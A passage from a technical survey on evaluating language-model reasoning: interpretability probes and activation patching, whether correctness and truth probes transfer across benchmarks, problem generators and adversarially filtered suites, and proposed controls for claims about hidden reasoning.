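Merin then re-tested the claim by Kudo and colleagues that models don't work out sub-answers while reading the question. Before the chain began, the same kind of probe on Qwen2.5-7B read B with 0.64 accuracy and A with 0.32, somewhat higher than in the original study. The accuracy for B exceeded the copy ceiling, but the operation swap didn't clearly show that the state followed the calculation the problem needed.

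For direct answers, Merin used a relay test, which needs no subspace. If the model works out B at its equation and carries it forward, at least one of the five tokens between the equation and the answer should hold B. The last of these tokens is the equals sign before the answer. The test replaces the whole state at all five tokens, after every layer, with the states from a partner problem. Here is an example of such a pair.

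| | Equations | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Partner | A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2 | 4 | 6 |

If the five tokens carry only B, the original run will receive a B of 4, add it to its own 1 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems. An answer of 5 would therefore be good evidence that the model carries B forward as a separate value.

Merin ran 1,000 pairs in which the first number in B's equation differed, as above, and 1,000 in which the second did. The predicted answer appeared in 0.3% of the first set and 0.2% of the second. As a control, Merin replaced the states at the token of the number that differed, and the predicted answer then appeared in 90% and 88%. The model uses the numbers in B's equation, but it almost never carries B on its own past that equation.

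This test can't detect a finished answer, because both problems in a pair have the same answer. Merin therefore ran another test with pairs whose answers differ. For example, one partner problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 2", whose answer is 5. Replacing the five states gave the partner's answer in 8.1% and 8.3% of pairs.

Merin had decided in advance to count a value as carried if the rate was at least 10%, and as not carried if it was clearly below 2%. This result met neither criterion, so it is unresolved. The tokens might carry a finished answer, or B together with the other number it needs, or copies of the operands. Most of the effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, but Merin looked for the effect's location only after seeing the result. If the equals sign counts as the start of the output, the finding fits the original claim that the answer forms late.

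The original kind of probe would have misidentified where the model uses B. When the model had to answer directly, the probe could read B at the last token of the question with up to 0.58 accuracy, compared with 0.20 for guessing. But replacing the whole state at that token never changed the answer.

The relay results come from one of the nine original models and one kind of problem, adding or subtracting single-digit numbers. They include only problems that the model answered correctly, and it solved 69% of random problems of this kind without a chain. Since there are few combinations of such small numbers, the model may have memorised the answers to many of them and never calculated B as a separate step. When the model wrote a chain, Merin couldn't determine whether it already held B before it started writing.

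## Whether a probe carries over from one suite to another

Some probes predict something other than a number. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right, a truth probe predicts whether a statement in the prompt is true, and others classify the kind of reasoning the model is using. These targets mean the same thing in any suite, so researchers can train a probe on trivia questions and test whether it still works on the word problem about Mia's stickers.

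Transfer means a probe trained on one suite works on another without retraining. Good accuracy on held-out items from the same suite is weaker evidence of generalisation, because those items share their writers, format and vocabulary with the training items. Suppose a model makes more mistakes on longer problems in GSM8K. A probe that detects only length will predict mistakes on held-out GSM8K problems, but it will fail on a suite where every problem is equally long.

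Some studies instead train a new probe on the second suite. If that probe works, the study has replicated the method, but the model's hidden states may still encode the information differently in the two suites.

### AUROC and surface baselines

Most of these studies report AUROC, another name for the AUC that Cox and colleagues used. For a correctness probe, AUROC is how often the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a model is right 95% of the time, a probe that always predicts "right" has 95% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

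A probe can reach a high AUROC from the question alone. Suppose a model solves 95% of the short problems in a suite and 60% of the long ones, and the suite has equal numbers of each. If we pick a correct and a wrong answer at random, the correct one comes from a short problem and the wrong one from a long problem about 54% of the time, and both come from problems of the same length about 41% of the time. A probe that detects only problem length therefore has an AUROC of about 0.54 + 0.41/2, or 0.75, although it has no information about how the model's attempt is going.

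A surface baseline is a predictor that uses only visible features like length. Researchers can compare it with a probe, or add the hidden states to it and see how much the AUROC rises. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. In each logic puzzle, the model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin left out attempts in which the model had already stated an answer.

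On the first set of 599 puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the model's output tokens. Differences in puzzle difficulty could explain much of that gap, so Kirin generated a second set of 1,164 puzzles and added six features of each puzzle to the baseline: the prompt's length, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. These are the results for the second set.

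| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and six facts | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.153 when the baseline had only token probabilities, and by 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109) with the full baseline. The hidden states and the six facts may predict the same errors for different reasons, so this two-thirds drop doesn't measure how much of the probe's signal was difficulty.

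Comparing a correct and a wrong answer to the same puzzle removes differences in difficulty. On the second set, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. However, a simple classifier based on word counts from the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 75%. The probe's scores therefore reflected more than difficulty, but the visible text was just as informative.

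Kirin also tested 2,000 problems from the GSM8K training set, reading the first 96 tokens. The hidden states added 0.059 to a baseline of token probabilities and problem features, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.156. Between answers to the same problem, the probe was right in 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Only 85 of the 1,907 held-out answers were wrong, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Nearly saturated suites generally have this problem because they leave few errors to predict.

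Many of the errors in an earlier GSM8K test were artefacts of its 224-token limit, under which 60.6% of answers counted as correct. When Kirin doubled the limit on other GSM8K problems, 94.2% of the answers that the script could read were correct. A probe trained on the original labels may have been predicting which solutions would reach the token limit before they were finished.

### Locating a failure

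A correctness probe can flag a bad solution without showing where it went wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested probes for flagging bad solutions and for locating the errors in them, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best baseline that didn't use hidden states by at least 0.05 in AUROC.

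The correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The probe was reliably better, but not by the required margin.

To find out why solutions failed, they restarted the model from points along each failed attempt and counted how often it reached the right answer. If the success rate was 10% or lower at every point, they treated the problem as beyond the model. Some attempts were still recoverable at every point tested. Others were recoverable until one step, such as a sign error, after which the model almost never reached the right answer.

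On the larger model, the correctness probe rated 81% of the failed attempts with a fatal step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the recoverable ones. But a second probe, trained on the same hidden states to predict the success rates of the restarts, ranked the two types in the opposite order. The ranking from a single probe is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents them.

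Finding the fatal step was harder still. The median fatal step came 70% of the way through an attempt for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the way through. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the fatal one.

- On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the fatal step failed to beat the rule in all 10 runs.
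- Averaging five such probes beat the rule with one way of weighting the training data, but not with the other.
- On the larger model, they tested only one kind of probe, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

The hidden states may still contain the location of the fatal step, since the labels came from at most 16 restarts per point, and for about half of the attempts the state saved for the last step came from an earlier one. In another comparison, a classifier that separated problems beyond the model's ability from those with a fatal step beat its baseline by 0.055 on the larger model, just above the required margin, and by 0.049 on the smaller one, just below it.

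### Another model's hidden states

Hidden states from a different model make a stronger baseline than a list of visible features. If they predict a model's mistakes as well as that model's own states do, the signal probably comes from the question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Masked by Consensus*, using states from the end of each question in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

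Across all questions, a model's own states had no consistent advantage over another model's states for predicting its mistakes. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on Llama's states could predict Qwen's mistakes by predicting Llama's. To rule this out, the researchers trained the probes on all questions but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

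On those questions, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on the factual suites, but no consistent advantage on MATH or GSM1k. The test favours a model's own states, because any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong prediction. The lack of an advantage in mathematics is therefore fairly good evidence that these probes mostly detected how hard the problem was. It makes sense that a model's own states help with facts, since two models may remember different things.

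The result applies to states from before the model starts its solution. A model's own states might be more useful once it has made a particular mistake, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Reasoning type or task format

The clearest warning about surface features comes from probes for types of reasoning. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, used 250 questions of each of three types:

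- deduction, which applies rules, from LogiQA 2.0
- induction, which generalises from observations, from the science test ARC-Challenge
- abduction, which picks the best explanation, from a suite called αNLI

A linear probe on Qwen3-14B identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. Another probe necessarily identified the source suite with the same accuracy, because each type came from a single suite. The first probe might have detected deduction, or just LogiQA's long passages and four answer options.

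Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to remove the part of the states predictable from the source suite, the number of options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained all of the original separation.

That conclusion is too strong. In this dataset, the source suite and the type of reasoning are the same label, so removing one also removes the other. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model reasoned in three different ways. The researchers acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal. The experiment does show that 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning modes when each mode has its own suite.

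They also tried to change the model's reasoning by shifting its states from one type towards another. This corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random shifts. However, they used at most 15 questions, so the test could detect only a large effect.

A transfer test would be more informative. If the probe detects deduction, it should also work on a second deductive suite with a different format.

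### From trivia to GSM8K

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe for correctness carries over from one suite to another. They gave six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, questions from TriviaQA and saved the hidden state at the end of each question. Their probe was the difference between the average state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong.

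They then applied this probe unchanged to other suites. As a surface baseline, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text (vectors from a separate model that represent the text's meaning). The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test suite | Trivia-trained probe | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, held-out questions | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
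| Countries of cities | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

The text baseline did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA for most models, but much worse on other factual suites. Anyone who needed a method that transfers would therefore have chosen the wrong one if they had compared only held-out accuracy on TriviaQA.

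On GSM8K, the probe performed close to chance. Its score was lowest, at 0.499, on the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, and training on more trivia questions didn't help. But the same probe did well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so it failed on word problems and not on arithmetic in general. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the result more broadly, as a failure to transfer to mathematical or arithmetic reasoning.

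The models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that they answered without writing out their working. In the study by Qu and Gomes, Llama-3.3-70B did far worse without a chain of thought. The GSM8K result may therefore not apply to models that write out their working.

A failed transfer can mean that the new suite's states lack the signal or that they encode it in a different direction. Training a fresh probe on the new suite helps distinguish the two. In this study, probes trained and tested on the same suite did reasonably well on every suite, so the GSM8K states contained something that predicted success, though this may only have been how hard each problem looked.

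Probes don't always transfer between factual suites either. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) moved correctness probes between three such suites. The probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the most common outcome for Llama 3.2 3B, but that advantage collapsed for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

Kazei suggests that training may be part of the reason, since Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Whatever the cause, a successful transfer in one model is weak evidence that the same probe method will transfer in another.

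If every hard question in a suite is about an event after the model's training data ends, a probe can predict mistakes from a surface feature such as a recent year. Kazei, who wrote one of the suites, therefore added obscure questions about older events to it. On this suite, the Qwen probe for correctness beat the best prompt-only baseline by at most about three percentage points, which was within the variation between test splits.

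### Truth probes and harder problems

Truth probes trained on arithmetic can also work on factual statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is in France". A probe trained on one-step calculations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated and combined ones. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether each statement was correct.

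The same probe did much worse on two-step calculations and even worse on three-step ones. A probe trained on two-step calculations still scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. Adding a step of arithmetic therefore hurt performance more than changing the subject completely.

New probes trained on the target suites suggest two different reasons for these failures. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe failed to detect it. For three-step calculations, even a probe trained on them scored only 0.59 with one of the prompts. The model may not have computed whether those statements were true by the end of the prompt.

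Whether the probe carried over also depended on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would do the same, because "Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair but is false. In the middle layers, the probe began to work on both kinds of statement. Testing it only on held-out plain statements would not have revealed the problem, since it was already almost perfect on those by layer 4.

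### Reasoning graphs on GSM8K

Some probes target the structure of a solution. In the sticker problem, the total of 60 depends on Mia's first 30 stickers and the 30 she buys, and the answer of 47 depends on the 60 and the 13. These dependencies form a graph. In *From Chains to DAGs*, Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026) trained probes to predict how far along the graph each statement is and how far apart two statements are. They started with ProofWriter, a suite of logic puzzles with explicit proofs.

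They then repeated the method on GSM8K, using GPT-5 mini to extract a graph from each worked solution. In both suites, the probes worked best in the middle layers. They do not report testing a ProofWriter probe unchanged on GSM8K, so this is a replication and not evidence of transfer. Baselines that used only word counts or the isolated statement did slightly better on GSM8K, which suggests that its wording reveals more of the structure.

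In these tests, the researchers added each statement to the problem and read the model's states at that statement. For Mia's problem, the model would be given "Mia has 60 stickers after buying more" before the probe predicted where that step belongs. A good prediction therefore doesn't show that the model would have produced the step without being given it.

Zhong and colleagues also adjusted the states of Qwen3-4B during its own attempts at ProofWriter puzzles, so that the probes' predictions moved towards the correct graph. Among 363 continuations of attempts that had originally failed, the number of correct answers rose from 47 to 63. This is some evidence that the model uses the structure, although the correct graph may have given it information about the solution. They report this experiment only for ProofWriter, so the evidence for GSM8K still comes only from the probes' predictions.

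### The case for a narrow probe

A probe can be useful even if it doesn't transfer to another suite. A homework app that handles only school word problems could train a correctness probe on its own questions and send the doubtful answers to a teacher. This would work even if the probe detected long questions rather than flaws in the reasoning, provided that long questions kept causing mistakes.

Kirin found that using a probe to withhold 30% of answers raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points. Training a probe can also take little data. In experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, 160 trivia questions were enough to train a fairly reliable probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540. If an app moved from trivia to word problems, its developers could therefore train a new probe instead of relying on the old one to transfer.

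This is a good defence of the probe as a tool, but the app's developers would still need to compare it with simpler methods. When Kirin used a probe to choose among finished answers, surface features did about as well. Once the model had answered the same question several times, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond a check of how far the answers agreed. The developers would also need to retest the probe after changing the model, the token limit or the kind of problem, since any of these could change which answers go wrong.

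## Task suites and controls that wider claims need

A claim that a model can solve the 600 problems in MultiArith needs no evidence beyond its results on those problems. A wider claim needs results on more kinds of problems, and controls that rule out other explanations for the score. The table gives rough minimums for five common claims.

| Claim | Least sample | Controls | Result that would refute it |
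|---|---|---|---|
| "Solves these items" | Every item, answered 10 times | Audited answers, enough room to finish | The average over repeated runs is clearly below the claimed score |
| "Solves this problem type with any numbers" | 300 random sets of numbers from a stated range, in 30 stories | The same sums without a story | A failure that recurs with the same numbers |
| "Solves mathematical problems" | 1,000 new problems from 10 sources, including proofs and flawed problems | Human solvers to gauge difficulty, independently checked answers | Repeated failure in a branch of mathematics that the claim covers |
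| "Reasons across domains" | 2,000 problems from 40 sources in eight domains | Surface baseline, correction for guessing, format check | Success that disappears outside mathematics |
| "Computes the answer internally before writing" | 500 pairs of problems for probing and 500 for patching | Copy ceiling, planted signals, a patch that works elsewhere | The state doesn't follow the operation, though the probe finds a planted signal that does |

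The second row lists 300 problems because a model that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of solving all of them. A perfect score therefore suggests a failure rate below 1%.

A random sample can still miss a small group of numbers that models handle badly. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) found that GPT-4's accuracy on basic tasks such as counting depended on the input values as well as the wording. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that capable models fail systematically on some GSM problems when the numbers vary. Evaluators should therefore also test numbers that are likely to cause trouble, such as ones that require many carries.

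### Problems written by programs

The easiest way to widen a suite is to write generators, programs that produce new problems and check the answers. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 of them in *Reasoning Gym*, covering algebra, arithmetic, geometry, graphs, logic, pattern puzzles and games. Each generator has settings for difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Other settings change a problem's structure or only its presentation.

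They also used the generators to train two small models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, then tested the models on GSM8K and MATH. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2 | 76.7 | 48.5 | 58.2 |

Stojanovski and colleagues call the GSM8K gains modest but consistent. Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a gain of 0.5 points is indistinguishable from no gain. Llama's 1.1-point gain on MATH could also be chance. Only Qwen's 9.7-point gain on MATH is clearly real, and some of it may come from learning to format answers. The training rewarded correct formatting, and the MATH prompts had no worked examples to show the format, whereas the GSM8K prompts had eight.

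Training on one kind of generated task often improved performance on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised Qwen's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. But all these tasks come from the same library and share a reward for formatting, so these gains are weaker evidence of broad reasoning than a gain on a test from another source would be.

Problems from the same generator share statistical patterns. Suppose a program writes logic puzzles by choosing rules at random and then checking whether a statement follows from them. The statement will follow more often when there are more rules, so a model can beat chance by counting rules. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) found that BERT, an early language model, was very accurate on new puzzles drawn from the same distribution as its training puzzles but failed on the wider set of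 possible puzzles, because it had learned statistical features of the training puzzles instead of the logic. The paper argues that such features are inherent to logic problems and often too complicated to remove. A model is most likely to score well by using them when its training and test problems come from the same program.

Generators can also have bugs. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, confirmed material defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks, including a scorer that gave full marks to any non-empty answer. They were presenting a rival collection of 50 generators and had already corrected their own tasks several times, so the count isn't a fair way to rank the two libraries. But the defects show that answers generated by a program need checking as much as answers written by a person. Testing each scorer on a few deliberately wrong answers would have caught the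 scorer bug.

Sileo and colleagues mixed generated problems into the training data of a model with 3 billion parameters. Problems from Reasoning Gym's 100 generators raised the model's score on DROP, a reading test, from 33.1 to 39.2, but its score on puzzles from BBH fell from 43.6 to 40.7. Training on many kinds of generated problems therefore doesn't guarantee improvement on every other benchmark.

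One response is to treat the generator as a unit of analysis. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does this by reporting how many kinds of puzzle a model can solve as well as how many individual puzzles. The design effect applies here too, so a thousand more problems from one generator provide little evidence about performance on problems from other generators.

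A few problems from each generator are often enough to show that a model's success is fragile. *PotARCin* (2026) retested GPT-5.4 on 20 kinds of grid puzzle, using extra examples of each. On tasks other than writing a program, the extra examples exposed failures in 15 of the 20 kinds, and in 11 of those a failure appeared within the first two extra examples.

### Problems that models have failed

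Another way to build a suite is to collect questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related prompts.

The two main scores are pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy on single attempts, and a stricter score, which requires consistent success across repeated attempts at all four prompts in a family. The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% but averaged only 85.8% on the stricter score.

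A drop of this kind comes partly from multiplying probabilities. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has a 0.97⁴, or 89%, chance of getting all four prompts right with one attempt at each. If it must be right on two attempts at each prompt, the chance falls to 78%. The top models did better than that, so they probably fail the same few prompts repeatedly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models tested, while general arithmetic makes up only 12 of the 544 prompts. The suite is therefore a poor measure of how reliably models solve sums like Mia's.

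Kelly and colleagues asked five models each candidate question four times and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that every model answers correctly 99% of the time has an 18% chance of passing this filter, while one that they answer correctly half the time almost always passes. The suite therefore contains far more troublesome questions than ordinary use would, so a pass@1 of 97% doesn't mean that a model fails 3% of everyday questions.

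The choice of models for the filter can favour some developers. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a question had more chances to be included because a Google or Anthropic model got it wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong, which continues this kind of selection. The design is sensible for tracking whether known weaknesses are disappearing.

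Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, applied a similar filter to much harder mathematics. Their suite has 340 graduate- or research-level problems, which mathematicians wrote from scratch, and 99 flawed problems that a model should decline to solve. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4% of the 340, GPT-5 26.4% and Kimi-2.5, the best open-weight model, 13.9%. Those models are several generations old, so the design is more informative than the scores.

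Most of the 340 problems were selected because several large open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, had all failed them. Another 112 problems came from a separate collection, ScienceBench, in which at least one model had solved each problem. Son and colleagues interpret the low open-weight scores as a sign that these models transfer less reliably to unpublished mathematics. But the filter removed problems that some of these models could solve, so it would have produced a gap anyway. The filter probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Kimi-2.5 and GLM-5 weren't among the models named in it and also scored far below Gemini.

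An outside organisation flagged about 5% of a random sample of the problems. Son and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the error rate, but the true rate could be higher because the checkers could well have missed errors in research mathematics.

The flawed problems came from submissions the team had rejected because they contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. Most of the flaws were honest mistakes, although The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* calls the problems intentionally flawed. Accidental flaws are more useful because planted ones may be easier to spot.

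A model scores only if it identifies the problem as flawed, and a vague refusal counts as wrong. GLM-5 did best, at 49.5%, while Qwen3-235B scored 2.7%. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned for longer, the share of ordinary problems it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5%, but its success on the flawed ones fell from 60.6% to 52.5%. With 99 problems, the fall could be due to chance, but there was no gain to match the one on ordinary problems. Noticing that a question has no answer therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from solving ordinary problems.

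A model that calls every problem flawed could do well on these 99. A better design would pair each flawed problem with a repaired version and give credit only when the model rejects the flawed version and solves the repaired one. In the sticker problem, for example, the flawed version could leave out how many stickers Mia gives away.

### Answers that aren't numbers

SOOHAK's problems require answers that a computer can easily compare. The Decoder reports that this requirement excludes large parts of higher mathematics, where the natural answer is a proof, a construction or a counterexample. Word-problem suites have the same limitation, which is a strong reason to add tasks whose answers don't depend on stated numbers.

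In one such task, the model might read that Mia has more stickers than Omar, Omar has more than Lena, and so on for five children, and then have to list their names in order. The task needs no arithmetic, so a calculation error can't make the answer wrong, and a probe can't get the answer by adding up copies of the operands. If a method helps with such tasks too, its benefit isn't limited to calculation.

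Programs can also check plans and proofs without comparing them to one fixed answer. Sileo and colleagues run a model's plans to see whether they reach the goal, and compile the model's proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *ArgGYM* (2026) covers 12 tasks about arguments whose conclusions new information can overturn. A logic program determines which arguments stand, and the generator discards any problem that doesn't require the intended kind of reasoning.

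Guessing inflates scores more on tasks with few possible answers. A model that can solve half of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest scores about 75%. Five names can be ordered in 120 ways, so the same model would score only about 50.4% on a task that asks for their order. Evaluators should prefer tasks with many possible answers and otherwise report the score that guessing would give.

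Names can also reintroduce the copying problem for probes, since the answer "Mia" is already in the prompt. Han and colleagues reduced this risk in their synthetic task by mentioning every candidate once, in the same role and in a random place, so that position and wording give no clue to the answer.

Answer labels can have patterns. When Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict which wrong option a model would mention next, they also trained one on shuffled labels as a control. The control probe should have scored about 33% but scored 43%, because models tend to discuss options in order. The researchers therefore did not count the real probe's success as evidence. A baseline that always predicts the next letter of the alphabet would be a useful control in such tests.

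Structured answers make it harder to say when an answer forms. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) compares AIME problems, which have a single integer as the answer, with multiple-choice questions and with ZebraLogic puzzles, where the model fills in a grid piece by piece. Parts of a grid can be ready long before the rest, so there may be no single moment at which the model settles on its answer. With Lean proofs, a model may also know the mathematics but fail because its code doesn't compile. A few trivial proofs would test whether the model can write valid Lean.

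### Redesigning a test of hidden reasoning

*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (November 2026) is one of the latest papers on hidden reasoning to use SVAMP, GSM-Hard and MultiArith as its "out-of-domain" tests. Suppose a new paper tests a method like that of Sheshanarayana and colleagues, which refines a few learned vectors over repeated passes before the model answers. The paper uses GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith and concludes that its method "improves reasoning". Sheshanarayana and colleagues claimed only a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

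*Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) provides evidence that wider tests can change the result. Yerram, He and Choi trained hidden-reasoning methods on written solutions of different lengths. With solutions of about 25 tokens, one method, CODI, scored 99.1% on MultiArith, matching a written chain of thought. With realistic solutions of about 350 tokens, CODI and a method of their own fell to roughly 35% of the written chain's accuracy. The longer solutions were for MATH problems, so length and difficulty changed together, but testing on MultiArith alone would not have revealed the failure.

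The claim needs a precise meaning before it can be tested. A reasonable version is that, with the same training data and computing power, the method makes models more accurate on problems that need several dependent steps, both in mathematics and elsewhere. These suites would test that version.

| Part | Contents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Old problems with new numbers | 100 problems each from GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith, with the original and four new versions of each | 1,500 |
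| New word problems | Unpublished problems from new writers, each with its own template | 500 |
| Answers that aren't numbers | 50 problems from each of 40 generators, five generators in each of eight domains | 2,000 |
| Flawed problems | 100 flawed problems, each with a repaired version | 200 |
| Total | | 4,200 |

The new numbers should stay within the original range and have about as many digits, and the answer should be a whole number. For example, a problem in which Mia starts with 30 stickers could be changed to 42, but not to 5,284,113. The SVAMP problems should come from 100 different seeds, and the method shouldn't be trained on SVAMP.

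If results on versions of the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 items provide about as much information as 500 independent ones. Adding the 500 new problems gives the equivalent of about 1,000 independent items, which is enough to detect a three-point gain 80% of the time under the assumptions used earlier for paired comparisons.

The 2,000 other problems need a separate calculation because the gain may differ between generators. Suppose that the true gain has a standard deviation of seven points across generators, about the same as for CALR's lead over DLR across suites, and that the method and its baseline disagree on 30% of problems, with one right and the other wrong. The average gain then has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the test can reliably detect a gain of about 4.6 points. Splitting the same 2,000 problems among 20 generators, with 100 each, would raise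 the detectable gain to 5.6 points. If generators within a domain produce similar problems, the standard error and both detectable gains are somewhat higher.

People should then audit the items. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* found that wrong reference answers are common in popular suites and hide real model failures. Two people could solve every old, new and repaired problem, plus 10 problems from each generator, without seeing the reference answers. They should also judge whether any added clause is ambiguous, since two language models agreed poorly about that in the distractor audit.

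#### Baselines with the same training and computation

A method should be compared with baselines that were given the same advantages, such as fine-tuning. Sheshanarayana and colleagues fine-tuned their method on GSM8K and SVAMP, but they describe two of the baselines, direct answers and written chains of reasoning, only as prompts. Some of the method's gain could therefore come from training on these suites. Kong and colleagues took all their baseline scores from another paper, which makes it even harder to ensure equal treatment.

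The redesign would train and test four versions of each model on the same data.

- One uses the full method.
- One answers directly.
- One makes the same number of passes with vectors that carry no information from one pass to the next.
- One writes a chain of thought with the same amount of computation.

The third version tests whether the vectors do anything beyond giving the model extra time. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) includes a similar control that replaces the hidden reasoning with uninformative pause tokens. Average accuracy fell by 7.2 points in one model and 11.3 in another, which is good evidence that the content of the vectors mattered there.

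Output length is a poor measure of computation. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Sheshanarayana and colleagues' method averaged 3.2 hidden refinement passes, while the written chain was 28 tokens long. If a question has 60 tokens, 3.2 passes process about 190 tokens, nearly seven times as many as the chain adds. The hidden passes may still be faster than writing the chain, since a model can process a question's tokens in parallel but has to write a chain one token at a time. A fair comparison should therefore match total computation and report time separately.

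Swapping the vectors between questions is a further check that needs no new training. It seems particularly important for this method because its description places the vectors before the question. In an ordinary left-to-right model, the state at a position can depend only on what comes before it, so the refined vectors would be the same for every question. The average number of passes differed between suites, so the actual code presumably avoids this. If accuracy stayed about the same after the swap, as it did for RoT, the vectors wouldn't contain the intermediate steps for the question being answered.

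The four versions should use at least three base models from different families, because a result from one model can be a poor guide to others. In the Countdown experiments by Ren and colleagues, training on the number game clearly improved the mathematics of Qwen3-14B, which started at 77.8% on MATH-500, but barely improved that of the larger InternLM2.5-20B, which started at 53.7%.

The researchers would resample whole templates and generators so that the margins of error allow for clustering. The claim would hold if the method beat every control in both mathematics and the other domains, with 95% intervals for the differences above zero. If it beat them only on word problems, the researchers could claim only that it improves accuracy on word problems. If the version with empty vectors did just as well, the extra computation would explain the gain.

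#### Planted signals and patches

The paper might also claim that the vectors contain intermediate results, such as the total of 60 in the sticker problem. This claim would require a probe that beats the copy ceiling on 500 pairs of problems that differ only in the operation, such as buying stickers or giving them away.

Researchers making wider claims would also need to know what the probe can detect. In a planted-signal control, they add a known signal to the hidden states and check whether the same probe finds it. Han and colleagues added a vector for the model's final answer at three strengths to the positions where their probe had found almost nothing. The table shows the probe's accuracy.

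| Model | Full strength | One tenth | One thirtieth | Nothing added | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.975 | 0.317 | 0.249 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.289 | 0.217 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

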